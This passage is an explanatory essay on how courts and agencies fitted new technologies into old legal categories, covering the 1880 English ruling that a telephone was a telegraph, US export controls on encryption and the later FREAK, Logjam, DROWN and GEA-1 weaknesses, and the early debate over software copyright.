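# How old legal categories were applied to encryption, software, online platforms, prediction markets and AI

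## How the law sorts a new technology into an old category

Legal classification is a decision by a court, an agency or a legislature about which existing body of rules governs a thing. It usually goes unnoticed. Existing law on sales and defective goods already covers a new kind of kettle, for example. Information technologies have been harder to classify because they often share features with two or three older things. US officials listed encryption with weapons. Congress and the courts treated software as writing and speech, judges argued over whether an online service resembled a publisher or a bookseller, and state and federal authorities have fought over whether prediction markets sell bets or financial contracts. Authorities are now deciding how to classify AI systems.

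A legal category, such as munition, publisher or swap (a kind of financial contract), carries a fixed set of rules for whatever someone places in it. The rules determine which regulator is in charge, whether people may go ahead until somebody forbids it or must wait for permission, who pays for harm, and whether an official acting alone can change the rules or only the legislature can. The category settles all four questions together, so a party that goes to court over one of them gets the answers to the other three as well.

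As Crootof and Ard (2021) point out in *Structuring Techlaw*, different US regulators have classified cryptocurrency as a currency, a security and a commodity, and each category carries different duties. Many disputes about how to tax cryptocurrency or treat it in a bankruptcy therefore depend on which category applies.

A legislature, an agency or a court can place a new technology in an old legal category, and how it got there affects how it can be removed. If a statute's definition is broad enough to cover inventions the legislature didn't foresee, only a new statute or a court's narrow reading of the old one can remove them. An agency may keep a list, such as the US Munitions List, which names the weapons and military items that nobody may export without a State Department licence. Officials can change an entry on that list without a vote in Congress. A court may reason by analogy, and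 its ruling then guides later courts that face the same technology. In 1859, for example, a California court had to decide whether a telegraph company was enough like the post to count as a common carrier, a business with fixed obligations to the public it serves.

Agency staff may also issue a no-action letter, a written statement that they will not recommend enforcement against a described activity. The letter leaves the category open, and a business can grow large while relying on it. In other cases nobody decides, and the existing wording determines how the law treats the technology. US federal gun law regulates sales and transfers because few people used to make their own guns. When 3D printers let people make guns at home, the makers fell outside the law, though nobody had chosen that result. Crootof and Ard stress that leaving existing law in place can shape later law as much as a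 new rule does.

### The telephone that was a telegraph

An English case of 1880 illustrates the broad definition. *The Telegraph Act, 1868*, let the Postmaster General, the minister who ran the Post Office, buy out Britain's private telegraph companies. An Act of 1869 gave him a monopoly on sending telegrams. It defined a telegram as any message sent by telegraph, and a telegraph as including "any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications by means of electric signals". The only such apparatus at the time worked by breaking and restoring a current to produce the clicks of Morse code.

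The telephone reached Britain in 1877, and in 1879 two companies, one using Alexander Graham Bell's patents and the other Thomas Edison's, opened exchanges in London. The Post Office took them to court. The companies argued that the telephone carried the human voice by a process nobody knew in 1869, so Parliament could not have meant its 1869 law to cover it.

In *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London*, the court held that a telephone was a telegraph and a conversation over it was a telegram. Mr Justice Stephen accepted that Parliament had not had telephones in mind, but said it had used "language embracing future discoveries as to the use of electricity". He also considered the law's purpose. An earlier Act, from 1863, had given telegraph companies the power to dig up streets and string wires over roads, and he thought it absurd that such powers should depend on how a wire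 carried information. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, a Treasury minister read the holding out to the House of Commons in 1898 and called its words "very wide".

Once the telephone counted in law as a telegraph, the Postmaster General regulated it, and nobody could run a telephone exchange without his licence. BT Archives' *Private and municipal telephone companies* (2008) dates the judgment to 20 December 1880 and records a 31-year licence starting on 1 January 1881. The licence kept each company inside a circle of four or five miles around the centre of a town. As Michael Kay's history *Troublesome telephony* describes, the companies also had to pay the Post Office a tenth of their gross receipts, rent long-distance lines from it, and keep non-subscribers out of their call offices. In 1911 an MP complained that the 10% royalty applied to the charge for moving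 a telephone from one room of a house to another, and the reply in Hansard (1911) confirmed that it did.

The minister could also change these terms. In 1884, under pressure from Parliament, the press and the companies, Postmaster General Henry Fawcett issued new licences that dropped the local limits and allowed public call offices but kept the royalty. In 1912 the Post Office took over almost the whole system. Legislation did not distinguish the telephone from the telegraph until 1951.

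In 1984 the European Court of Human Rights decided *Malone v. The United Kingdom*, a case about telephone tapping. The court's account of English law still relied on the 1880 ruling to show that the old offences of disclosing a telegraph message covered telephone calls, which neither side disputed. The Post Office had sued to protect the money the state had invested in telegraphs, but a century later the ruling served a different and arguably useful purpose, protecting callers' privacy. Lawyers and economists call this path dependence. An early choice makes later alternatives harder to adopt, so its effects outlast the reasons for it.

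### What "misclassified" can mean

Misclassification means putting a thing in a category whose wording or purpose does not fit it. But people use the word for at least three complaints, and each needs a different remedy.

One objection to applying an old category to a new technology is that the words do not fit. According to the editors' summary in *Legal Testimony, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), January 20th, 1880*, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, swore that neither Bell's telephone nor Edison's could correctly be called a "telegraph". That was a weak point because the 1869 Act defined the term so widely. Cloned embryos are a better example. A British Act of 1990 defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but cloned embryos are not created by fertilisation. The House of Lords held in *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle* that the Act still covered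 them, because its purpose extended to them. The Court of Appeal had reached the same result the year before, applying the telephone case.

Another complaint is that a law's words may fit a new technology when its purpose does not. Crootof and Ard give the example of a speed limit, which plainly applies to a self-driving car. If its point is that human drivers react slowly, it may be needless there, but if its point is to cut pollution, it makes as much sense as ever. Stephen's ruling is open to this sort of doubt. His argument from purpose drew on the 1863 Act, and it gives a good reason for a telephone company to have the right to lay wires, but much less reason for the state to have the sole right to carry speech along them. The blog post *classifying communications services* finds the judgment reasonable and blames Parliament, arguing that since nobody in 1869 had thought of the telephone,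 nothing about it could have justified the monopoly. But the preamble of the 1868 Act gives the aim as a "cheaper, more widely extended, and more expeditious" telegraph service, which one could read as a wish for a single public network, whatever travelled over it. The argument from purpose could therefore go either way.

The remaining complaint is that the results are bad even though the rule's words and purpose both fit the new technology. Someone who thinks a state monopoly was a poor way to run telegraphs will think the same of telephones, however carefully the law sorts them. That objection is to the rule itself, and answering it means changing the rule. Crootof and Ard note that people often talk past each other here, with one asking whether Uber drivers are employees and the other asking whether calling them employees leads to fair outcomes.

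A label is accidental in a useful sense only if nobody with the power to choose had weighed this category, for this technology, against the alternatives. Showing that the drafters failed to foresee the technology proves little, because that is true of nearly every old statute. The telephone's classification as a telegraph was at most partly accidental by this test. Hansard records that in August 1878 the MP Joseph Cowen objected to a clause in a new Telegraphs Bill that would have given the Post Office every telegraphic invention "now existing or in prospect". The Postmaster General, Lord John Manners, answered that he already meant to drop it. Parliament therefore had the question before it and left it undecided. Two years later the Post Office got much of what the clause had offered by relying on the 1869 wording. The breadth of that definition may have been an accident as far as telephones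 went, but the Post Office used it deliberately.

### How an analogy sets hard

Where no definition settles the matter, lawyers argue by analogy, and Crootof and Ard give the fullest account of how they do it. An analogy helps people understand an unfamiliar thing, draws attention to some of its benefits and dangers, and brings in a precedent that favours one side. Because the side whose analogy prevails often wins the case, each side has reason to offer one that leaves something out. Crootof and Ard cite the US Supreme Court's 2014 case on Aereo, a company that rented subscribers tiny antennas for recording broadcast television and sending it to their own devices. Aereo's lawyers compared the service to a home antenna and a video recorder, which were lawful. The majority compared it to cable television, which would have needed permission from the copyright holders. The dissent compared it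 to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card.

Their advice is to look for what they call "legally salient characteristics", the traits that matter for the particular rule. Wagons and cars both have four wheels. That matters for a rule about axles and is irrelevant to a speed limit. It follows that an analogy can be right for one question and wrong for another, and right in one decade and wrong in the next. They also warn about framing. If the question is which of two old categories fits better, the answer will be one of the two. If it is whether any of them fits, the answer may well be that someone should write a new law. (Whether new law is the better course is a dispute of its own.)

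Crootof and Ard describe two ways a poor analogy can become entrenched. People may value a settled rule enough to put up with its faults. The category also changes the technology, because companies build what the rules reward, and the technology comes to fit its label. The danger is greatest early on, before anyone knows what a technology will mostly be used for. One of their examples, however, shows that an entrenched label can have little effect. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 put submarines under the rules for surface warships, which had to see a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. Submarines have no room for passengers, and navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, though technically it still binds the states that signed.

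### Whether the label did the work

A sceptic will say that people choose legal labels to suit their interests, and that if the powerful always get the label they want, the label explains nothing. Thomson's change of position supports this view. In 1876, according to *UK Telephone History*, he called Bell's telephone "the greatest by far of all the marvels of the electric telegraph", but in 1880 he swore that it was not a telegraph at all. The Post Office moved the other way. In February 1878, as Hansard records, Manners told the Commons that the telephone was unsuitable for public telegraphy, but before the end of 1879 his department was claiming it as a telegraph. Both sides seem to have chosen the label that served them.

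I do not think the objection goes that far, because the Post Office needed the wording of the 1869 definition. It had recently given up the clause that would have granted it new inventions outright, so without the definition it would have had to go back to Parliament. Interests explain who argued for which label, but they explain less well why one side won, and they do not explain at all why a ruling about telegraph revenue still governed questions about phone tapping in 1984.

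Still, some evidence supports the sceptic. Wallsten (2005), in *Returning to Victorian Competition, Ownership, and Regulation*, compared European countries around 1900 and found that government control of telephones depended mainly on the state's involvement in the telegraph. The British government owned the telegraph, so it might well have taken over the telephone whatever the law called it.

So the effect of a label has to be shown case by case. It can help, for example, to compare countries that applied different rules to the same technology. Wallsten found more telephones and lower prices where companies competed and had no reason to fear that the state would seize their assets. That is decent evidence that the rules attached to the label "telegraph" mattered, but much weaker evidence that the label itself did.

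The long-distance network grew quickly after the licence terms loosened in 1884, which again suggests that the terms had held it back. But they were not the only possible cause. Kay's *Troublesome telephony* disputes the received view that the state held the British telephone back. Subscribers complained of poor service, and most paid £15 to £20 a year. A telegraph boy in London earned seven shillings a week, or about £18 a year, so hiring one to carry messages was cheaper than a telephone at the top rate. The companies' patents also kept rivals out until 1890 and 1891.

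A rival product that escaped the label would be the clearest test, and the telephone nearly provides one. In *Postmaster General v National Telephone Co Ltd* (1909), the House of Lords held that the monopoly under the 1869 Act covered lines between different owners' premises, but not a line between two premises of the same owner. A mill could therefore connect its office to its own warehouse without a licence, but needed one to run a wire to a customer using the same instruments. The number of private wires is hard to estimate, so we don't know whether they spread faster, or by how much.

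### The American machinery

Encryption, software, online platforms and prediction markets were mostly put into legal categories in the United States, and a few features of its legal system affected all four. Congress passes statutes. Federal agencies, such as the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps, apply those statutes, write detailed rules under them and bring cases. Agencies have only the powers that Congress gave them, and the courts make the final decision on what a statute means. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so an agency's choice of category now matters less.

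Each state has its own laws and regulators. Under federal preemption, valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it, and sometimes all state law in a field. A company may therefore want its product placed in a federal category mainly so that it answers to one federal regulator instead of fifty state regulators.

Lawsuits take years, so a party will often ask at the start for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the other side from acting until the case is over. The judge considers, among other things, whether the party is likely to win and whether it would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The ruling rests partly on a prediction, but a young industry may have to operate under it during its most important years. The losing side can appeal to a federal court of appeals. Most of these courts cover a group of states, called a circuit, and bind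 only the courts within it. A disagreement between two of them is called a circuit split, and the Supreme Court often takes a case to resolve it. Until it does, the same product can be legal in one state and illegal in a neighboring one.

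## Encryption on the arms list, and the weaknesses this left behind, 1954 to today

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, mostly armies, embassies and spy agencies used it, and the United States controlled its export as it did that of guns and warships. The Mutual Security Act of 1954 let the President license exports of arms and of technical data about them, and the State Department issued the licenses through the Munitions List. The Arms Export Control Act replaced that provision in 1976 and kept the list.

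The category suited encryption when officials chose it. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes cryptography after the Second World War as an almost entirely military technology, as nuclear energy was. This concession has some credibility because Diffie helped invent the public-key methods that now protect web traffic, and he and Landau both worked for a computer maker and opposed the controls. A few companies sold cipher machines, but their best customers were governments that could not build their own. Diffie and Landau think the civilian voice scramblers of the time had about as much to do with military cipher machines as glowing watch dials had to do with atomic bombs.

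The telephone companies of 1880 could argue about wording, but American software firms could not, because the export regulations came to name cryptographic software explicitly. Businesses had also come to need codes. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher based on an IBM design, for its own sensitive but unclassified data, and banks and other businesses took it up. Computers had also begun to exchange messages without a person at either end. People on a telephone can recognise a voice or ring back to check who is speaking, but two computers have to rely on cryptography.

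The rules loosened slowly. Until 1983 every export of a cryptographic product needed its own State Department licence. By 1990 the government had moved products that only checked passwords or detected tampering to the Commerce Department, which controls "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Products for banking transactions could use encryption of any strength. The rules for software that kept ordinary customers' information secret were harder to settle.

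### What the list required of a software company

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress requested, gives the fullest account of what a company faced in 1992 if it wanted to sell a word processor with document encryption in Germany.

The company had to apply to the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls, either for a licence to sell to particular foreign customers or for a ruling that the product belonged on the Commerce Department's list instead. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also makes codes for the US government, advised the State Department on both. It therefore made sense for companies to talk to the NSA before filing, and these talks often settled how the product would have to change. The NSA told the Council that it usually decided within a few weeks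 of a formal application, but companies counted the wait from the first conversation. One was still waiting after more than a year for a licence that its government contacts had described as a formality.

The Council set out the differences between the two lists:

| | Munitions List (State Department) | Commerce Control List (Commerce Department) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before export | Required | Generally not required |
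| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
| Deadline for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Equivalent foreign products | Officials may ignore them | Officials must consider them |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |
| Periodic review of what is listed | No | Yes |

The reasons for a refusal could also be secret, in which case the company never learned them.

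In 1992 the government offered a way to take some encryption software off the arms list. Diffie and Landau describe a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a maker of cryptographic software. The NSA's chronology, which the Council printed, names the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. Under the deal, mass-market software moved to Commerce Department control almost automatically if it used RC2 or RC4, two RSA ciphers, with keys of no more than 40 bits. The company could not let customers swap in a stronger cipher or run the same data through both. Any public key that protected the exchange of the 40-bit key could be no longer than 512 bits. To check compliance, the State Department sent the company a test message and a key, and the product had to produce the expected result.

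The State Department published these terms in a newsletter, so officials could change them without asking for public comment. The terms led companies to make export-grade encryption, which they deliberately weakened so that it would fall outside the munitions category and they could sell it abroad. A word processor with 40-bit encryption, for example, was legally not a munition.

Officials also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but had an interface for customers to add it, although the regulations did not mention such products. According to the National Research Council, companies disliked the practice but did not challenge it.

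### How weak 40 bits was

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. An attacker with no cleverer method can try them all, and will on average succeed halfway through. The three sizes that mattered in the 1990s were:

- 40 bits: 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion keys
- 56 bits (DES): 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion keys, which is 65,536 times as many
- 128 bits: 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys

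In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, broke a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. He used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines, and it took eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. That machine tried about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key would take about 2,700 years, and trying every 128-bit key about 10²⁵ years.

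An attacker can use more machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with some 250 workstations. Volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet broke a 56-bit DES key that June, almost five months after RSA set the challenge. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. It could test about 90 billion keys a second, enough to try every 40-bit key in twelve seconds. In January 1999 the same machine and a network of volunteers together found a DES key in 22 hours.

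The National Research Council found no analytical reason for the 40-bit limit and concluded that it was probably a political compromise. Diffie and Landau give a reason to think that the NSA disliked the limit too, and did not simply pick a length it could break. An interception device has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. When few messages are encrypted, it can pick those out as interesting, but when many are, even weakly, it can no longer sort them and the recordings fill up with junk. On this view, a weak cipher in every copy of a popular program might have hurt the NSA more than a strong one in a few copies.

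### Researchers, PGP and the Clipper chip

The government first tried to control ideas about encryption. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, to warn that a coming conference talk by members of Martin Hellman's group at Stanford might break the export laws. The talk was about public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never shared a secret agree on a key over an open line. The law covered "technical data" about listed items as well as the items themselves, so giving the talk to an audience that included foreigners could count as an export. The National Research Council notes that the employee wrote unofficially. The talk went ahead after Stanford's lawyers reviewed the question.

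In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the President's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required private researchers to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. That July a federal appeals court, in *United States v. Edler*, upheld the rules on technical data by interpreting them to cover only data "significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List". The NSA turned to voluntary review. From 1980 researchers could send it their papers before publication, and it seldom requested changes. Diffie and Landau conclude that the government had lost control of research and publication but found it could still control what people put to use.

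In 1991 Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose spent more than a year investigating whether he had broken those rules. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not try to stop the book, and in January 1996 prosecutors dropped the case without explanation. Officials still maintained that they could control source code on a disk, though not on paper.

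In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES, and officials feared a mass market in phones they could not tap. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which used a secret 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and could use it to decrypt calls it had authority to tap. Almost every written comment opposed the plan, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. AT&T put the chip in its phone, which few people bought.

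The government would not have needed a voluntary chip like Clipper if it could have legislated on domestic encryption. Officials never seriously tried to get such a law from Congress, and the export list was their strongest tool. In 1995 they tried to combine export controls with key escrow by offering to move 64-bit encryption software off the Munitions List if a government-approved party held the keys.

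### The case for the controls and the case against

The Council's committee spoke at length with intelligence officials, who accepted that in the long run encryption would spread and their access to foreign communications would shrink. The controls were meant to delay this, let the government see what companies were building, and give it some influence over the designs.

The case for using export controls to delay the spread of encryption was stronger than critics allowed. Major powers made their own ciphers, which American export rules could not affect, but many other intelligence targets used whatever came with ordinary office software, most of it American. US firms accounted for more than half of the world's information technology sales. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, found no foreign-made general-purpose program with encryption. Critics cited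 a survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, that had counted 1,181 cryptographic products worldwide. The committee looked through the brochures and manuals for the foreign ones. One British product accepted a single-character password. The committee found American products no better on average, but concluded that the controls had slowed the use of cryptography around the world and that this was a real gain for intelligence.

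The officials could not say in public how large the gain was because the evidence was classified, so anyone without a clearance had to take it on trust. The committee's other reservation was that encryption was also rare inside the United States, where anybody could sell it, so the controls were only part of the reason it was rare abroad.

The industry's argument began with overseas sales, which made up about half of American technology companies' total. A separate strong version for the home market cost little to write but a good deal to support, and its existence made clear to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. So companies tended to sell only the weak version. Netscape sold boxed copies of its browser with strong encryption in American shops and offered a 40-bit version as a free download. Most Americans used the 40-bit version because downloading was more convenient. This is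 about the clearest comparison in this history, since the company and the program were the same. The National Research Council concluded that the export controls had weakened encryption inside the United States, where the law put no limit on it.

Small firms suffered most from the uncertainty, and some left encryption out altogether. Several companies would talk to the committee only in confidence, because they feared public complaints would count against their next application.

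The estimates of lost sales were less solid. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey by another industry body that put known losses in 1993 at $160 million. The Business Software Alliance said in 1993 that $6 billion to $9 billion of American companies' revenue was at risk. A study for the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer manufacturers, estimated that by 2000 the annual exposure would be $3 billion to $6 billion in cryptographic products, and $30 billion to $60 billion more in the computer systems sold with them. Each figure came through a group whose members wanted the rules relaxed, and revenue "at risk" may never be lost. A customer who bought a German database instead of an American one might have done so because of the price, not the encryption. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Its own minimum estimate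 was a few hundred million dollars a year, which it thought likely to grow fast.

### The reforms of 1996 and 2000

The committee found that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages" and recommended that companies be free to export products with DES. Many opponents of the controls had expected it to side with the government. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances, and its chair had been a senior official in Ronald Reagan's State Department.

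The Clinton administration did not take the advice. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, which formally made it an ordinary dual-use product. But the State Department staff who had handled the applications moved too, and the President's order set aside the rules that would have made the biggest difference. Officials did not have to consider whether similar products were available abroad, and nobody could contest the point in court. For two years companies could export DES fairly freely if they promised to develop products that let the government recover keys. The Justice Department also joined the process, and officials began to speak less of foreign intelligence and more of terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles.

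In September 1998 the government allowed exports of 56-bit products without the promise. By then customers wanted 128 bits, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had just broken DES in under three days. A bill to take most of the decision away from the President was also gaining support in the House. In September 1999, as the bill headed for a vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would rewrite the rules itself. Diffie and Landau read this as a way to drop the policy while keeping the power to set it. Lawsuits by Bernstein, Karn and Junger over the right to publish code added pressure.

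The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000, and key length stopped being the main test. A company could export a widely sold "retail" product after one government review, and could ship if it had heard nothing after 30 days. Publishers of open-source code only had to notify the Commerce Department. Controls stayed on many sales to foreign governments and on equipment to protect large communications networks, the targets whose communications the NSA most wanted to read. Other pressures had also helped bring about the change. The army wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which would be secure only if companies built secure products. Programmers abroad could also add encryption to open-source software faster than anyone could stop them.

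### What stayed in the software

The export-grade options remained after 2000. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, it sends a list of the ciphers it can use, and the server picks one. The protocols for this, SSL and its successor TLS, dated from the 1990s and included export-grade ciphers so that American servers could connect to browsers sold abroad. Many servers went on accepting these ciphers long after browsers had stopped offering them.

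On 3 March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues at INRIA had discovered. An attacker between the browser and the server changes the browser's request for ordinary encryption into a request for the export kind. The server replies with a temporary 512-bit RSA key, the maximum length in the 1992 terms. A correct browser would refuse a key it had not asked for, but a bug made several browsers accept it. The attacker then factors the key, which means finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make it, and can read or alter the traffic. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put the price of factoring at about $100 of rented computing.

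The time needed to break an export key was not much of an obstacle, because servers often reused the same key. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains that generating keys takes computing work, so common server software made one export key at start-up and kept using it. The vulnerable sites included those of the White House, the tax authority and the NSA, as well as the FBI's tip page.

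Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily for servers that accepted the weak export keys. On the day the bug was announced, 36.7% of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted accepted them. A week later, 6.5% did. Among the million most popular sites, the share fell more slowly, from 9.6% to 8.5%. Browser makers fixed the bug within days or weeks, and by March 2016, according to Adrian, 1.8% of the trusted servers still accepted export keys.

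Logjam, which a partly overlapping team published in May 2015, targeted the other common way of agreeing on a key, the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Both sides know a large prime *p* and a number *g*. The browser picks a secret *a* and sends *gᵃ* mod *p* (the remainder after dividing *gᵃ* by *p*). The server picks a secret *b* and sends *gᵇ* mod *p*. Both can then compute *gᵃᵇ* mod *p*, which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper has to work out *a* or *b* from the values sent, and for a big enough prime nobody knows a practical way to do that.

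Breaking Diffie–Hellman is practical when the prime *p* is 512 bits long. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) used the fact that most of the work depends only on *p*. After a week of computing on each of the two most popular 512-bit primes, they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Of the popular sites that accepted export-grade Diffie–Hellman, 92% used one of these two primes. The attack switches a connection to the weak option much as FREAK does, but it exploits a flaw in the protocol rather than a buggy browser. The server signs the numbers it sends but not the name of the cipher it has chosen, so a browser that has asked for strong encryption cannot detect that it is getting the export version.

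Logjam affected 8.4% of the top million websites and, according to Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), 14.8% of the mail servers that offered encryption. The main browsers responded by refusing short primes.

The DROWN attack of March 2016 showed that a protocol nobody used could still endanger modern connections. SSL version 2 dates from 1995 and was replaced within about a year, but many servers still accepted connections that used it. Its export mode sent all but 40 bits of the key unencrypted. An attacker records modern connections to a server, then sends the server altered copies of the recorded key messages over the old protocol. Because only 40 bits are hidden, the attacker can try every possibility and learn from the server's reply a little about what each message decrypted to. After enough replies, the attacker can recover the key to a recorded connection.

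In the typical attack described in *DROWN*, the attacker watches 1,000 connections, opens 40,000 more and does 2⁵⁰ steps of calculation. The researchers did this in under eight hours on computers rented from Amazon, for $440. The attack worked against 33% of all secure web servers and 22% of those with trusted certificates. Adrian's scans had found that only 17% of web servers still supported the old protocol. The other vulnerable servers were exposed because they shared a key with another machine, often a mail server, that did. According to the site run by Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016), only the people running the servers could fix the problem, and browsers could do nothing about it. Almost four weeks later, 28% of all secure web servers were still vulnerable.

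The last case is GEA-1, a cipher with a 64-bit key that ETSI, a European standards body, designed in 1998 to protect mobile internet traffic on second-generation phone networks. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained the secret design from an anonymous source and found, in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021), that two of its three registers, which together hold 64 bits, can start in only 2⁴⁰ states. Someone who has intercepted the traffic and can guess 65 bits of it can therefore recover the key with 2⁴⁰ trials and a 44.5-gigabyte table. To see whether this was an accident, the researchers tried a million random versions of the same design, and none was nearly as weak.

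ETSI's designers were explicitly required to make the cipher exportable. According to TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design*, an ETSI spokesperson later told reporters that export rules had "limited the strength of GEA-1". These were European rules. In 1998, French law treated ciphers with no more than 2⁴⁰ possible keys more leniently, but the ETSI documents do not specify which country's limits the designers had in mind.

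By 2021 GEA-1 was hardly in use. In a survey of 100 network operators, none relied on it and 38 preferred no encryption. ETSI had banned it from phones in 2013, yet all six models from 2016 to 2018 that Beierle and colleagues tested still supported it, including an iPhone and a Samsung Galaxy. An attacker with a fake base station could make such a phone fall back to GEA-1 and so recover the key from an earlier session that had used a stronger cipher. From January 2021 the industry's certification tests checked that new phones did not support GEA-1. Ruhr University Bochum (2021) reported that ETSI had also decided that future phones should drop GEA-1's successor, GEA-2, which the same researchers had broken with more effort.

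### How much of this the label explains

I think any export control that capped encryption strength would have caused most of the damage, whatever list encryption was on. The first version of TLS came out in 1999 with export-grade options, two years after commercial encryption had left the Munitions List. GEA-1 is stronger evidence, because its weakness came from European rules and the American list played no part. In 1996, the administration changed the category but kept the restrictions and set aside the Commerce rules that got in the way. Its aim was to protect interception, and officials would probably have found some legal way to do it.

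The munitions label gave officials discretion with no deadline and no judge, and it let them set a figure like 40 bits without explaining it to anyone. Under the ordinary Commerce rules, a company could have gone to court with evidence that foreign rivals sold the same thing. It might well have lost, because foreign firms had few products equivalent to an American word processor with built-in encryption. My guess is that the label prolonged the weak-encryption years somewhat and made them more arbitrary, but did not create them. The best evidence against this view is that the 512-bit limit that made FREAK and Logjam possible was a 1992 condition for leaving the Munitions List, and a different list might have had different conditions.

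Adrian thinks FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before the designers of SSL wrote its third version. That seems right about FREAK's origin, but no law required anyone to keep the weak options after 2000. Fifteen years later, the operators of a third of trusted web servers still kept them, mostly for compatibility and on the assumption that an old option nobody chose was harmless. That was careless maintenance, and the browser bug and the gap in the TLS signature were ordinary engineering mistakes.

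The misclassification was also not accidental in the sense this report uses. The legal category's wording covered encryption throughout, and its purpose did too until civilians began to need encryption. After that, officials had the alternative available in 1992, 1996 and 1998, and each time they went only as far toward it as they had to.

### The controls that remain

Encryption is still under export control, though few people notice most of the controls. Ciphers designed specially for military or intelligence use are on the Munitions List, as they were in the 1950s. Commercial encryption is on the Commerce Department's list, which later took in AI chips and model weights, and is still regulated under the framework set in 2000. Most products are exported under a standing exception, which requires a yearly report or, for more sensitive items such as large network equipment, a technical review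 before export. Exports to embargoed countries and some sales to foreign governments need a licence. Since 2021, people who publish open-source code with standard encryption have not had to send the notification that the 2000 rules required.

The Commerce list still uses key-length thresholds that are older than the rules around them. Products fall outside the main encryption controls if their keys are at most 56 bits for symmetric ciphers, or 512 bits for RSA and Diffie–Hellman. Keys that short are no longer secure.

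## Software as writing: copyright and free speech, 1978 to today

American officials claimed control over Philip Zimmermann's code on a disk but not in a book, and in doing so took a side in an older argument over whether a program is a text or a machine part. Copyright law and free speech law both came to treat software as a kind of writing. Judges then spent decades deciding how to treat writing that also makes machines work.

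### The commission and the novelist

In the 1970s, a program could plausibly have fallen under copyright or patent law. Copyright covers an author's way of expressing something. It costs almost nothing to obtain, lasts for decades and forbids copying, but anyone may write their own version of the same idea. A patent covers an invention, and the inventor has to show that it is new and explain how it works. Patent protection then lasted only 17 years, but a patent holder can stop even a rival who invents the same thing independently. The Copyright Office had registered programs since 1964, with some doubt about whether it should. In 1972 the Supreme Court refused a patent on a method of converting numbers inside a computer.

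Congress rewrote copyright law in 1976 but could not decide how to treat software. It kept the existing rules in place while it waited for the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), which it had set up in 1974. In *Testimony of Arthur J. Levine Before the House of Representatives*, Levine, the commission's former executive director, counted 23 meetings and hearings and more than 100 witnesses. No commissioner was a computer scientist or an electrical engineer, though many of the witnesses were.

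In July 1978 CONTU recommended that Congress say explicitly that copyright covers programs. It also proposed that anyone in rightful possession of a copy be free to run and adapt it. Unlike reading a novel, running a program involves copying it into the computer's memory, so without that right a customer could infringe copyright just by using what he had bought.

The novelist John Hersey, one of the commissioners, wrote a dissent with a part headed "Distortion by Shoehorn". In *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey*, he accepted copyright in the written forms a programmer sets down early on, but he called the finished program "a machine-control element, a mechanical device". The Constitution lets Congress protect the "Writings" of authors, and Hersey did not think a device could be a writing.

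The majority replied that the 1976 Act already excluded processes and methods of operation, so copyright would protect the programmer's expression but not how the machine works. This assumes that the two can be separated. A novelist can tell the same plot in many ways, but a programmer often writes a routine in a particular way because it is the fastest or because the hardware allows no other.

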